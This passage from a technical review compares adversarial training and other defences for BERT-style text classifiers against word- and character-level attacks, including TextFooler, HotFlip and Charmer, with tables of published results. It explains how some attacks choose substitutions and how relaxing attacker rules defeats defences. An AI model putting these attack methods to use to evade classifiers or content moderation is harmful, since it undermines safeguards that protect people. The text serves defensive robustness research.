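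Attacks made against another model are also much easier to resist than new attacks on the model itself. Yoo and Qi collected IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the standard BERT, and the A2T-trained BERT classified 94.0% of them correctly. New TextFooler attacks on the A2T-trained model still succeeded 66.0% of the time, so an evaluation that reused the stored attacks would have greatly overstated the model's robustness.

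### Earlier experiments on smaller networks

Zang and colleagues measured how training on one word attack changes the success of that attack and of two others. They first trained a bidirectional LSTM on SST-2. This older kind of network reads a sentence word by word from both ends. They then attacked it on its own training sentences, added 692 attacked sentences to the training set (10% of its original size), and trained it again. This is data augmentation in the terms used here.

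The three attacks take their substitute words from embedding neighbours, WordNet synonyms, and HowNet, a dictionary that breaks each word's meaning into basic units. The first column of figures gives each attack's success rate on the original network, in per cent. The other columns give the change after training, in percentage points.

| Attack in the test | No attacked sentences | Trained on embedding attack | Trained on WordNet attack | Trained on HowNet attack | HowNet attack, valid sentences only |
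|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 67.70 | −2.60 | −0.60 | −3.53 | −5.10 |
| WordNet | 73.30 | −2.67 | −3.50 | −3.13 | −3.53 |
| HowNet | 93.80 | −1.07 | +0.03 | −2.93 | −4.33 |

These effects are small. The strongest attack still succeeded on about nine sentences in ten after training. With samples of 1,000 sentences, a success rate near 70% is uncertain by about 1.5 points, so several of the changes could be due to chance. Zang and colleagues also picked out by hand 692 attacked sentences that kept the correct label, and training on these lowered success further for all three attacks (last column). They did not publish clean accuracy after training, so the results don't show whether training reduced it.

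Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, tracked clean accuracy. Their attack represents the text as a point, finds the nearest place where the classifier's decision changes, and picks the WordNet synonym that moves the text furthest in that direction. They continued training already trained convolutional and LSTM networks, adding new successful attacks in every epoch.

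As training went on, the attack succeeded less often and had to replace more words. Clean accuracy declined gradually on IMDB, where the networks started at 88.5% and 85.7%, but did not decline on AG's News, a set of short news items in four topics, where they started at 92.2% and 91.2%.

The strength of the attack does not easily explain this difference. The attack replaced about 15% of the words in a news item but only 3% in a film review, and human readers disagreed with the original label more often on attacked news than on attacked reviews. Both facts would suggest a larger loss on news. The size of the training set may matter more, since AG's News has 120,000 training examples and IMDB has 25,000, but Meng and Wattenhofer did not test this.

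### Augmentation, altered text and perturbed embeddings

The broadest comparison of training methods puts seven of them side by side on BERT. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, trained on IMDB and on MR, and attacked every model with TextFooler, A2T, the particle-swarm attack of Zang and colleagues, and BAE, which takes its substitutes from a masked language model. The seven methods fall into three families:

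- Two add altered sentences before training without aiming them at the model. SSMBA masks some of the words and has a language model fill them in, and back-translation translates the text into another language and back.
- Three attack the text during training. These are A2T, A2T-MLM and BERT-Attack, another attack that uses a masked model.
- Two perturb the embeddings with three gradient steps. PGD trains on the correct label at the perturbed point, and LDS penalizes any difference between the outputs at the perturbed and original points, as TRADES does.

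The success rates below are averages over the four attacks.

| Training | Accuracy, IMDB (%) | Accuracy, MR (%) | Attack success, IMDB (%) | Attack success, MR (%) | Training time, IMDB (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.49 | 85.27 | 63.8 | 62.0 | 79 |
| SSMBA | 93.49 | 85.24 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 113 |
| Back-translation | 93.44 | 84.96 | 41.6 | 56.5 | 211 |
| A2T | 92.59 | 83.58 | 59.5 | 56.1 | 1,601 |
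| A2T-MLM | 92.70 | 83.90 | 49.2 | 57.2 | 1,494 |
| BERT-Attack | 92.63 | 84.61 | 52.6 | 56.1 | 1,495 |
| LDS | 93.24 | 86.49 | 71.4 | 61.5 | 163 |
| PGD | 93.80 | 86.59 | 66.2 | 60.5 | 158 |

Training on attacked text lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points. PGD raised accuracy on both datasets, by 0.3 and 1.3 points, but did little to improve robustness on MR and made the IMDB model easier to attack. Even training with A2T took about 27 hours, compared with 79 minutes for standard training.

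Altinisik and colleagues' averages only partly support their conclusion that training on attacked text gives the most robustness. On MR, back-translation did about as well as the three attack-based methods. On IMDB, it did better than all of them, with almost no loss of accuracy and in about a seventh of the time. The researchers suggest that long reviews give the translator more room to produce varied sentences.

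The 2022 results for A2T training conflict with those Yoo and Qi reported in 2021. A2T training raised IMDB accuracy by 0.5 points in the 2021 experiment but lowered it by 0.9 points in the 2022 one. It cut the A2T attack's success rate from 42.9% to 12.7% in 2021, but only from 59.5% to 51.1% in 2022. TextFooler's success rate on IMDB fell by 19 points in 2021 and rose by about 6 points in 2022.

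Altinisik and colleagues say they used the settings from the original papers, and the two standard models have similar accuracy, so the cause is unclear. But a training run that barely reduces the success of the attack it trains on has probably not worked as intended, which makes the 2022 figures weaker evidence of how much A2T lowers accuracy.

Accuracy dropped more when the test reviews came from a different dataset than the training reviews. For models trained on MR and tested on Yelp reviews, training with A2T lowered accuracy from 87.1% to 83.6% and training with BERT-Attack lowered it to 80.4%, while PGD raised it to 88.2%. In 2021, A2T training also lowered the MR-trained BERT's accuracy on reviews from outside MR, from 90.6% to 88.5%, though its accuracy on MR did not fall.

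### Why accuracy rises or falls

Yoo and Qi attribute their gains to regularisation, a general name for constraints that keep a model from fitting accidents in its training data. Altinisik and colleagues work through a one-number model that shows how this happens. The model predicts $y$ as $\theta x$, and ordinary least squares sets $\theta$ to $\sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2$. With an added penalty on the change in the prediction when $x$ shifts by $\delta$, as in LDS, the solution becomes

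$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i \left(x_i^2 + \delta^2\right)}$$

The $\delta^2$ in the denominator shrinks $\theta$ towards zero, so the prediction changes less when the input changes. A mild attack shrinks $\theta$ slightly, which can improve accuracy on new data when the training data are noisy, but a strong attack can lower accuracy by shrinking $\theta$ so much that the model ignores useful information.

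Attacked examples also enlarge the training set, which could raise accuracy without any regularising effect. Yoo and Qi tested this by adding about the same number of sentences made with SSMBA or back-translation. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy stayed at 93.94% with SSMBA and 93.97% with back-translation but rose to 94.49% with A2T, so extra text alone does not seem to explain the gain.

Altinisik and colleagues propose that training with the embedding methods makes individual neurons specialise in parts of speech. The evidence is thin, partly because they measured specialisation in models trained to tag parts of speech, not in the sentiment models whose accuracy had risen. A simple predictor using only the ten most relevant neurons scored 34.2% for standard BERT, 35.3% for PGD and 38.6% for LDS, although PGD had better sentiment accuracy than LDS.

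#### A shift in the training distribution

Attacked text differs from ordinary text, and a model that has to fit both may fit ordinary text less well. Zhu, Liu and colleagues, in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, a preprint from September 2025, examine this for perturbed embeddings. Each gradient step is $\delta_t = \alpha g_t$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss and $\alpha$ now stands for the step size. A step raises the loss by about $g_t \cdot \delta_t$, which equals $\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2/\alpha$. After $k$ steps,

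$$L\Big(\theta, x + \sum_{t=1}^{k}\delta_t, y\Big) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2$$

The loss on attacked input therefore already includes the loss on clean input, plus a part that grows with the perturbation. As the steps get larger, the second part comes to make up most of the loss.

As Zhu and colleagues increased the step size for BERT on SST-2, robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell, until training no longer converged. They also compared PGD with FreeLB, which averages the losses after each step and so gives the attack part a total weight of $(k+1)/2$ instead of $k$. Standard training gave 92.3% clean accuracy and 8.1% robust accuracy under TextFooler, FreeLB gave 92.2% and 10.0%, and PGD gave 89.1% and 13.0%.

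The step-size test shows that perturbation size drives the trade-off, but it can't separate the effect of a shift in the data from that of the growing weight of the attack term, because larger steps increase both. The amount of accuracy lost for a given gain in robustness can also vary. When Zhu and colleagues let training adjust the weight of each step, FreeLB reached 15.7% robust accuracy with 91.6% clean accuracy.

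Another of their results fits poorly with a simple shift account. When they added sentences made by TextFooler to the training data of their version of PGD, robust accuracy under TextFooler rose from 16.1% to 52.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 89.0% to 92.7%. Zhu and colleagues warn that attacks share lists of substitute words, so a model trained on one attack's output has in effect trained on part of the test. That would explain the gain in robustness, but not why clean accuracy didn't drop.

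#### Model capacity

A network may also be too small to both learn the task and resist attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that small image classifiers trained on strong attacks ended up giving every image the same label.

The evidence for text is indirect. Zhu and colleagues found that training with PGD lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 by 3.2 points for BERT, but by only 0.8 points each for RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two improved versions of BERT. RoBERTa is only slightly larger than BERT, so better pretraining is at least as likely an explanation as greater capacity. With A2T, RoBERTa had no such advantage, and it lost slightly more accuracy on SNLI than BERT did.

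#### The share of attacked examples

Training with Mądry and colleagues' objective uses only attacked examples, while A2T mixes them with clean ones. The smaller share of attacked examples might explain why A2T lowers accuracy less. Yoo and Qi tested this on IMDB by varying only the share of examples that A2T attacked in each epoch. A larger share did not reliably make BERT more robust, and they found that the exact share made little difference.

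For a mild attack, the share seems to matter less than the source of the substitutes, since replacing A2T with A2T-MLM turned a small gain into a loss. A similar test with a strong attack such as TextGrad could give a different result, because each attacked sentence would pull the model further from ordinary text.

### Results from 2025

More recent evidence on A2T attacks is mixed. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, trained BERT to detect hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, both with attacked examples making up 10% of the training data and without any. They tested the model after each stage and again on all three tasks at the end.

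Right after each stage, the version with attacked examples was less accurate, by 2.3, 0.3 and 2.2 points. The final test, with A2T as the attack, gave these percentages:

| Task | Clean accuracy, ordinary data | Clean accuracy, with attacked examples | Robust accuracy, ordinary data | Robust accuracy, with attacked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 69.9 | 69.8 | 55.0 | 52.5 |
| Political bias | 62.4 | 68.2 | 45.2 | 48.9 |
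| Gender bias | 70.6 | 68.6 | 47.3 | 50.3 |

Turbal and colleagues conclude that training on attacked examples reduces accuracy and improves robustness, especially on the first task. But BERT's robust accuracy fell on that task. Each test set has 1,000 texts, so differences of two or three points are close to what chance would produce, and only the accuracy gain on political bias is clearly larger. Turbal and colleagues also report that larger models such as RoBERTa-large and GPT-2-large gained more robustness from this training than smaller ones did, as expected under the capacity explanation.

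Their experiments that trained without attacked examples show that clean accuracy can improve while robustness gets worse. When they trained BERT on a related task before training it to detect gender bias, its accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.8%, but the average success rate of the TextFooler and A2T attacks also rose, from 43.6% to 55.8%.

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) compares defences that need no list of synonyms. Wang and Lin did not train on substituted words, so their benchmark provides a baseline for methods that do. It includes their own method, TTSO++, which during training divides the network's output scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. TTSO++ sets the temperature to 10 plus half the entropy of the prediction. Entropy measures uncertainty and is at most about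 0.7 for two labels.

The accuracies are for BERT and the training times for RoBERTa:

| Training | Clean accuracy, SST-2 (%) | Robust accuracy under TextFooler, SST-2 (%) | Clean accuracy, MR (%) | Robust accuracy under TextFooler, MR (%) | Training time on SST-2, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5 | 6.6 | 85.6 | 3.9 | 1 |
| PGD | 92.6 | 8.7 | 85.9 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 92.0 | 8.6 | 86.3 | 6.7 | 2.6 |
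| TTSO++ | 91.8 | 43.3 | 86.0 | 38.1 | 1.1 |

Training with PGD raised clean accuracy on SST-2 by about one point in Wang and Lin's experiment but lowered it by three points in Zhu and colleagues'. Wang and Lin used a smaller step size and about a tenth of the training data, which again suggests that perturbation strength and training set size affect how clean accuracy changes.

TTSO++ seems to make classifiers far more robust without lowering accuracy, but this result needs a stricter test. TextFooler uses changes in the output probabilities to guide its search, so a defence that reshapes those probabilities may only hide the classifier's weak points from it. Wang and Lin attribute the gain to less overconfident predictions, but they ran the attacks with default settings, which don't correct for distorted probabilities.

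Both 2025 comparisons of defences concentrate on BERT and its relatives because these did better at ordinary classification than the chat models they tested. Wang and Lin therefore left out Llama 3 and Phi-3, two models from 2024. Zhu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, correctly classified 87.7% of text messages as spam or not spam without being given any examples, compared with 99.5% for a trained BERT. Those chat models are now old, and the comparison may not hold for their successors.

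## Experiments that train on character attacks

Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2024) trained BERT on Charmer attacks, and its clean accuracy fell by about five points. But in *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used character changes to train a news classifier built on a different kind of network, and it made slightly fewer errors on clean text than the standard version did.

### How HotFlip picks a character

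The classifier in this experiment reads text one character at a time. Each character enters the network as a one-hot vector, which is a list with one entry per character of the alphabet. The entry for the actual character is 1 and all the others are 0. Flipping an "a" to a "b" lowers the "a" entry to 0 and raises the "b" entry to 1. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each entry, so the estimated effect of the flip is

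$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

where $x_i^{(a)}$ is the entry for "a" at position $i$. HotFlip computes this difference for every position and every character and picks the largest. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has about 14,000 possible flips, and one forward and one backward pass through the network score all of them. An insertion pushes the rest of the word one place to the right, so HotFlip treats it as a series of flips. It treats deletions the same way, with the shift going left.

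The estimate is accurate only for small changes, but a flip is a full step from 0 to 1. HotFlip partly compensates by keeping the ten most promising altered texts and computing new gradients for each after every change. The attack may change at most 10% of the characters, and it never produces a word that is already in the vocabulary. In one example, replacing "mood" with "mooP" in an item about Soweto changed the label from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%).

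A network that reads characters directly is still vulnerable to misspellings. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the words with internal representations most similar to that of "loral" were "moral" and "coral".

### Training on HotFlip

For training, Ebrahimi and colleagues simplified the attack. They computed the gradient once per text and made the highest-scoring flips all at once, changing up to 20% of the characters. They left out insertions and deletions, which take longer to generate, and tested the models on flips only. They used the AG's News dataset, which has 7,600 test items.

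They compared this with two kinds of training that need less computation, one that adds noise to the character embeddings and one that uses random character changes. The last column below can be calculated from the other two if the success rates cover only texts that the model classified correctly.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
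| Standard | 91.73 | 98.16 | 1.7 |
| Random character changes | 91.40 | 95.63 | 4.0 |
| Noise on character embeddings | 91.97 | 87.43 | 11.6 |
| HotFlip | 92.35 | 69.32 | 28.3 |

The gain in clean accuracy amounts to about 47 more test items classified correctly. Some of it could be chance, but there is no sign of a loss. As with A2T, the training probably worked as regularisation. The ban on creating real words may also have helped, because it keeps most wrongly labelled examples out of the training data.

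The attack still succeeded on more than two thirds of the texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model having been trained on flips chosen in a single step, while the attack recomputes gradients after every flip.

### Character-based embeddings and random edits

Random changes did little in the HotFlip experiment, but *Joint Character-Level Word Embedding and Adversarial Stability Training to Defend Adversarial Text* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports much better results with a method based on them. Classifiers that look up whole words in a fixed list replace any misspelling missing from the list with the same "unknown" symbol, which loses the information in the word. Liu and colleagues instead use a small network to build each word's embedding from its letters, so that "exciellent" can end up close to "excellent".

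They then train on each sentence $s$ together with a copy $s'$ in which every word has one random edit. They draw new edits in every epoch, and the objective is

$$L_{\text{true}}(s, y) + \alpha\, L_{\text{noisy}}(s', y) + \beta\, L_{\text{diff}}(s, s')$$

$L_{\text{true}}$ and $L_{\text{noisy}}$ are the ordinary losses on the clean and the altered sentence. $L_{\text{diff}}$ is the squared difference between the embeddings of the original and the misspelled words. It resembles the second term of TRADES, but it compares embeddings instead of outputs and uses a random alteration of the sentence instead of the worst one. Both weights are 1.

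The test attack ranks words by gradient size and makes at most one random edit to each word in that order, until the edit distance reaches 30. The table compares a standard bidirectional LSTM with one that uses character-based embeddings and the training described above.

| Dataset | Training examples | Clean accuracy, standard (%) | Clean accuracy, defended (%) | Accuracy under attack, standard (%) | Accuracy under attack, defended (%) |
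|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 6,920 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 50.4 | 67.2 |
| AG's News | 120,000 | 92.2 | 90.7 | 53.4 | 83.7 |
| DBpedia, 14 topics | 560,000 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 51.7 | 96.6 |
| Yelp, 2 labels | 560,000 | 95.8 | 95.9 | 82.6 | 92.1 |
| Yelp, 5 labels | 650,000 | 64.5 | 66.3 | 46.6 | 59.8 |

The defended model lost 6.4 points of accuracy on the smallest dataset, which has 6,920 training sentences from film reviews, and 1.5 on AG's News, but none on the three largest datasets. Smaller training sets also tended to go with larger losses in the word-attack experiments. However, the loss on film reviews may come from the embeddings rather than the edits, because the network has to learn how letters make up words and has few sentences to learn from. Another network that reads characters, trained without a defense, scored only 70.1% on the same dataset.

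*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, distinguishes training that builds the perturbation into the loss from training that exposes a model to altered examples. Liu and colleagues do both, and they measured the parts separately on AG's News with a second version of their model:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-word embeddings | 92.2 | 53.4 |
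| Character-based embeddings | 92.0 | 71.0 |
| with $L_{\text{diff}}$ | 91.7 | 76.0 |
| with $L_{\text{noisy}}$ | 91.9 | 84.4 |
| with both | 92.2 | 84.3 |

The embeddings and the altered sentences accounted for nearly all the gain, and no part changed clean accuracy by more than about half a point.

The attack is weak, however, because it makes random edits to carefully chosen words and never tries a second version. It therefore resembles the random edits used in training, and a search for the worst edit would probably lower these accuracies a good deal. The paper's abstract also claims that the models defend against 93.19% of the gradient-based attacks, but that figure is 100 minus the average relative drop in accuracy. Average accuracy under the attack was 79.9%.

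Liu and colleagues also tested the models on real spelling mistakes, using a list of about 38,000 misspellings. They replaced every word covered by the list with one of its misspellings. Accuracy on DBpedia fell to 75.0% for the standard model and 97.7% for the defended one. This test is more relevant than deliberate attacks for a classifier whose misspelled input comes mostly from careless typing.

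### Repairing words before classification

Another way to handle misspellings is to correct them before the text reaches the classifier. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a separate network, called a word recogniser, in front of the classifier. The recogniser takes each word's first letter, last letter and a count of the letters in between, and predicts the intended word from these and the surrounding sentence. In an example that accompanies the paper's code, it turns "nicset atcing I have ever witsesed" into "nicest acting i have ever witnessed". Because the recogniser does not use the order of the inner letters, swapping two of them has no effect.

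The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and returns "unknown" for anything else. Pruthi and colleagues tried leaving unknown words as they were, replacing them with the neutral word "a", and passing them to a second recogniser trained on a larger collection of reviews.

They compared these with data augmentation and adversarial training on BERT, using film-review sentences. The attacker could insert, delete or swap inner letters, or replace one with a letter from a neighbouring key, but could not change words shorter than four letters or very common words. They tried every permitted change for one-edit attacks, so those figures are exact under these rules, and used a greedy search for two-edit attacks.

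| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, one edit (%) | Robust accuracy, two edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Data augmentation | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, second recogniser | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

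Adversarial training hardly helped against attacks with one edit and made BERT worse against attacks with two. Pruthi and colleagues found that the model learned the attacked training sentences well but did not generalise to attacks on new words.

Training on Charmer worked far better in 2024, even though the attacker had no such rules. Pruthi and colleagues trained on randomly selected edits that fooled the model, not on the most damaging edit for each sentence. They probably also had less training data, since the common version of SST-2 includes phrases as well as whole sentences. The 2019 failure is therefore weak evidence against adversarial training in general.

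The version with the second recogniser was the most accurate, getting 6.9% of words wrong in attacked text, but the neutral-word version resisted attacks better despite getting 10.6% wrong. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by what they call sensitivity, the number of different outputs an attacker can produce by editing a word, divided by the number of edits tried. Sensitivity was 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word. The classifier receives the same input for every misspelling that becomes "a", so the attacker has fewer inputs to choose from.

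The neutral word can also reduce clean accuracy. In a test where BERT classified 200 sentence pairs by whether both sentences had the same meaning, accuracy fell from 89% to 84% because the recogniser replaced correctly spelled names.

### Grouping words that share a typo

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) takes low sensitivity further by grouping words instead of trying to recover the intended one. The method sorts 100,000 common words into groups in advance, then replaces each word, and every typo of it, with the most frequent word in its group. BERT trains and runs only on the replaced text.

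Two words conflict if they share a typo. "At" and "aunt" can both become "aut", so a system that sees "aut" cannot know which one the writer meant. Putting both in one group removes the problem, but BERT can then no longer tell them apart. If all words that are linked by shared typos go into one group, the groups become large and "at" ends up with "about", although those two share no typo. Jones and colleagues therefore choose the grouping $C$ that maximises

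$$\Phi(C) = \gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C) + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C)$$

$\mathrm{Stab}$ (stability) falls when typos of the same word land in different groups, and $\mathrm{Fid}$ (fidelity) falls when several common words share a group. Both give frequent words more weight. With $\gamma = 0$ only stability matters, and with $\gamma = 1$ every word has its own group. As $\gamma$ increases, clean accuracy rises and so does the gap between clean and robust accuracy, so robust accuracy rises and then falls. On film reviews it was highest at $\gamma = 0.3$.

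The grouping also makes exact testing possible. The attacker may make one edit in every word but can't move or change the first and last letters, which gives "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 variants. After the replacement step, only a few different texts remain, and for 66% of the film-review sentences there is only one. Jones and colleagues ran the classifier on all of them, so the robust accuracy they report is verified for this attacker. For the other systems, they had to use a limited search.

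| Defence | Clean accuracy, SST-2 (%) | Robust accuracy, SST-2 (%) | Clean accuracy, six tasks (%) | Robust accuracy, six tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | at most 8.7 | 86.2 | at most 6.6 |
| Data augmentation | 92.2 | at most 17.1 | 83.1 | at most 12.2 |
| Word recogniser | 89.6 | at most 53.2 | 78.2 | at most 35.3 |
| Groups, $\gamma = 0$ | 80.6 | 80.1 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Groups, $\gamma = 0.3$ | 83.1 | 80.7 | 76.1 | 71.3 |

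The groups lower clean accuracy by ten points on average, but attacks of this kind then have almost no effect. The loss is smaller if the attacker may only reorder the inner letters of words, because far fewer words conflict. The most stable grouping then loses 4.8 points instead of 13.5, and no attack succeeds.

### Relaxing the attacker's rules

In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer to test both defences on SST-2. Clean accuracy was 92.43% without a defence, 88.53% with the word recogniser and 83.94% with the groups. They first held Charmer to five rules from the two original papers, then lifted the rules one at a time.

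| Rules for the attacker | Success rate, word recogniser (%) | Success rate, groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| May edit words under four letters | 74.61 | 0.96 |
| May edit the same word twice | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| May change the last letter | 93.91 | 71.72 |
| May change the first letter | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| May use any character in the dataset | 99.22 | 98.09 |
| No rules | 100 | 100 |

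Removing the rule on short words did not change the groups because Jones and colleagues had already allowed for edits to short words. Each of the last three rules on the list had been necessary for most of the protection.

The character rule matters most because it also forbids spaces. A space in the middle of a word makes two words, neither of which has the right first and last letters. The word recogniser corrected "ch rming" to "cold running" and "asto nding" to "also nothing", which removed the opinion from the review. The groups are also weak because Jones and colleagues replace any string that is not a permitted typo of a known word with a blank. An attacker who can insert a percent sign can therefore delete whichever word the classifier relies on.

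The original rules come from studies of reading, which found that people can read words with scrambled inner letters if the first and last letters stay in place. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that an attacker doesn't need to keep every word readable as long as the sentence keeps its meaning. Spammers and people who evade moderation have no reason to follow the rules. The early attack on Perspective used the dots and spaces that the rules exclude.

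Robust accuracy makes it easier to compare the defences with adversarial training. For the word recogniser, the figure in the column for one free edit has to be calculated. Without rules, Charmer made an average of 1.28 edits to the defended sentences. A successful attack takes at least one edit, so at least 72% of the successful attacks needed only one, and robust accuracy against one free edit is at most 24.8%.

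| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, five rules (%) | Robust accuracy, one free edit (%) | Robust accuracy, up to ten free edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 3.1 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Word recogniser | 88.5 | 26.3 | at most 24.8 | 0 |
| Groups | 83.9 | 83.1 | not published | 0 |
| Training on Charmer | 87.2 | not published | 69.5 | not published |

When the attacker could make one unrestricted edit, BERT was less robust with the word recogniser than with no defence, and its clean accuracy fell by 3.9 points. Training on Charmer made BERT far more robust to the same attacker but lowered clean accuracy somewhat more. This supports Abad Rocamora and colleagues' view that adversarial training is the more promising defence. However, their test was uneven, because they let Charmer make up to ten edits against the two repair defences but only one against the model they had trained.

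Any trade-off between accuracy and robustness therefore depends on the attacker that the researchers assumed. Using the groups lowers clean accuracy by 8.5 points and raises robust accuracy by 80 points if the attacker can't insert spaces, but doesn't raise it at all if the attacker can. The same caution applies to HotFlip training, which Ebrahimi and colleagues tested only on flips.

An attack with narrow rules can also make an undefended model look safe. TextAttack's ready-made recipe for the attack of Pruthi and colleagues includes the minimum word length and the ban on editing a word twice. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran it on an ordinary BERT that judges whether a sentence answers a question, it succeeded on 17.7% of the examples, while Charmer succeeded on 97.7%.

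## Tests on attacks the model was not trained on

Attackers choose their own methods, so a defence is more useful if it also works against attacks its designers did not plan for. The experiments so far give little reason to expect this. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on Charmer, it gained no protection against TextFooler, and training on TextGrad gave no protection against Charmer. A2T training noticeably reduced TextFooler's success only on long film reviews.

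### How a transfer test works

The results of a transfer test are easiest to read as a grid. Each row is a model trained on one attack, and each column is an attack used against it, with an extra column for clean accuracy. Cells where the training and test attacks match show whether the training worked at all, and cells where they differ show how far the protection carries over. A row for standard training is the baseline, and a row for training on several attacks at once shows whether the protections combine.

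The tester has to run each attack from scratch on every model, with the same budget each time. The attacks also have to differ in substance, since two word attacks that take their substitutes from the same list test nearly the same thing.

### FAT: training on perturbed embeddings

Training on word attacks usually requires a list of substitute words, and an attacker may use a different one. Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, cite earlier experiments in which defences lost much of their effect when the two lists differed. Their method, FAT, perturbs the embeddings instead of using a list, so every attack in their tests is new to the model.

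For a text with $n$ words and embeddings of $d$ numbers each, FAT does the following in every epoch:

1. Look up the perturbation $\delta'$ that the same text received in the previous epoch.
2. Build a small starting perturbation in which every entry has the same sign as in $\delta'$ but a new random size: $\delta_0 = U(0, \epsilon_0) \odot \mathrm{sign}(\delta') / \sqrt{nd}$.
3. Take a single gradient step that raises the loss: $\delta = \delta_0 + \epsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$, where $g$ is the gradient at $\delta_0$.
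4. Train the model to give the correct label at the perturbed embeddings, and store $\delta$ for the next epoch.

In the first epoch the signs are random. Yang and colleagues set $\epsilon_0$ to 0.05 and $\epsilon$ to 0.2.

Both shortcuts are based on measurements with 1,000 film reviews. Perturbations from one gradient step and from several steps had the same sign in over 90% of their entries, so the extra steps seemed to add little. Perturbations of the same review in successive epochs had the same sign in 77% to 97% of entries. Unrelated perturbations would agree in about half.

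Because FAT takes a single step, it needs only two backward passes through the network per example and epoch, compared with $T+1$ for PGD with $T$ steps. Yang and colleagues compared ten epochs of PGD with five steps against 30 epochs of FAT, so both methods used the same number of passes. The table gives their results for BERT. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. TextBugger is an attack that mixes character edits with word swaps.

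| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, TextFooler (%) | Robust accuracy, BERT-Attack (%) | Robust accuracy, TextBugger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Standard | 95.0 | 24.5 | 20.3 | 48.7 |
| IMDB | PGD | 95.0 | 26.3 | 21.3 | 52.3 |
| IMDB | FAT | 95.0 | 70.8 | 55.1 | 75.0 |
| AG's News | Standard | 94.9 | 20.5 | 6.5 | 42.7 |
| AG's News | PGD | 94.8 | 37.2 | 32.8 | 58.2 |
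| AG's News | FAT | 95.1 | 62.3 | 48.0 | 63.6 |
| QNLI | Standard | 90.6 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 10.9 |
| QNLI | PGD | 90.6 | 28.1 | 24.0 | 33.8 |
| QNLI | FAT | 91.1 | 48.3 | 33.0 | 44.3 |
| DBpedia | Standard | 99.3 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 53.3 |
| DBpedia | PGD | 99.4 | 66.5 | 51.8 | 79.9 |
| DBpedia | FAT | 99.4 | 92.0 | 81.3 | 92.9 |

FAT raised robust accuracy under all three attacks on all four datasets without lowering clean accuracy. Increasing the perturbation size $\epsilon$ did not improve robustness. Clean accuracy stayed nearly constant for $\epsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.4, and both clean and robust accuracy declined above 0.4.

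FAT's lead over other defences is less certain. Yang and colleagues copied most of the BERT figures for the other methods from a 2022 paper. Against TextFooler on IMDB, FAT is 43 points ahead of the copied figure for TAVAT, another method that perturbs embeddings. When Yang and colleagues ran both methods themselves on RoBERTa, the lead was only 7.6 points. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa may explain the change, but part of the larger gap could also come from differences in set-up between the two papers.

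Much of the gain depends on long training. FAT's robust accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB was 37.8% after ten epochs and 70.8% after 30. PGD also improved with longer training, and after 30 epochs it slightly outperformed a version of FAT that starts from random perturbations. Shorter training may explain why earlier experiments with perturbed embeddings found so little robustness. Yang and colleagues don't report results for 30 epochs of standard training, so it is unclear how much the extra epochs alone would improve robustness.

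TextFooler relies on output scores, which a defence can distort, so Yang and colleagues also used GBDA, an attack that follows the model's gradients. Under GBDA, the FAT-trained BERT had a robust accuracy of 46.8% on IMDB and 26.5% on AG's News, compared with 0.4% on both for the standard model. FAT therefore does protect the model, but the TextFooler results overstate how much. Against MAYA, an attack that rephrases whole sentences as well as swapping words, the FAT-trained model's robust accuracy on IMDB was only 8.8%, compared with 4.3% for the standard model.

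None of these attacks changes only characters. TextBugger can succeed by swapping words, so its results don't show how well a FAT-trained model would resist Charmer.

### A full grid for text-scoring models

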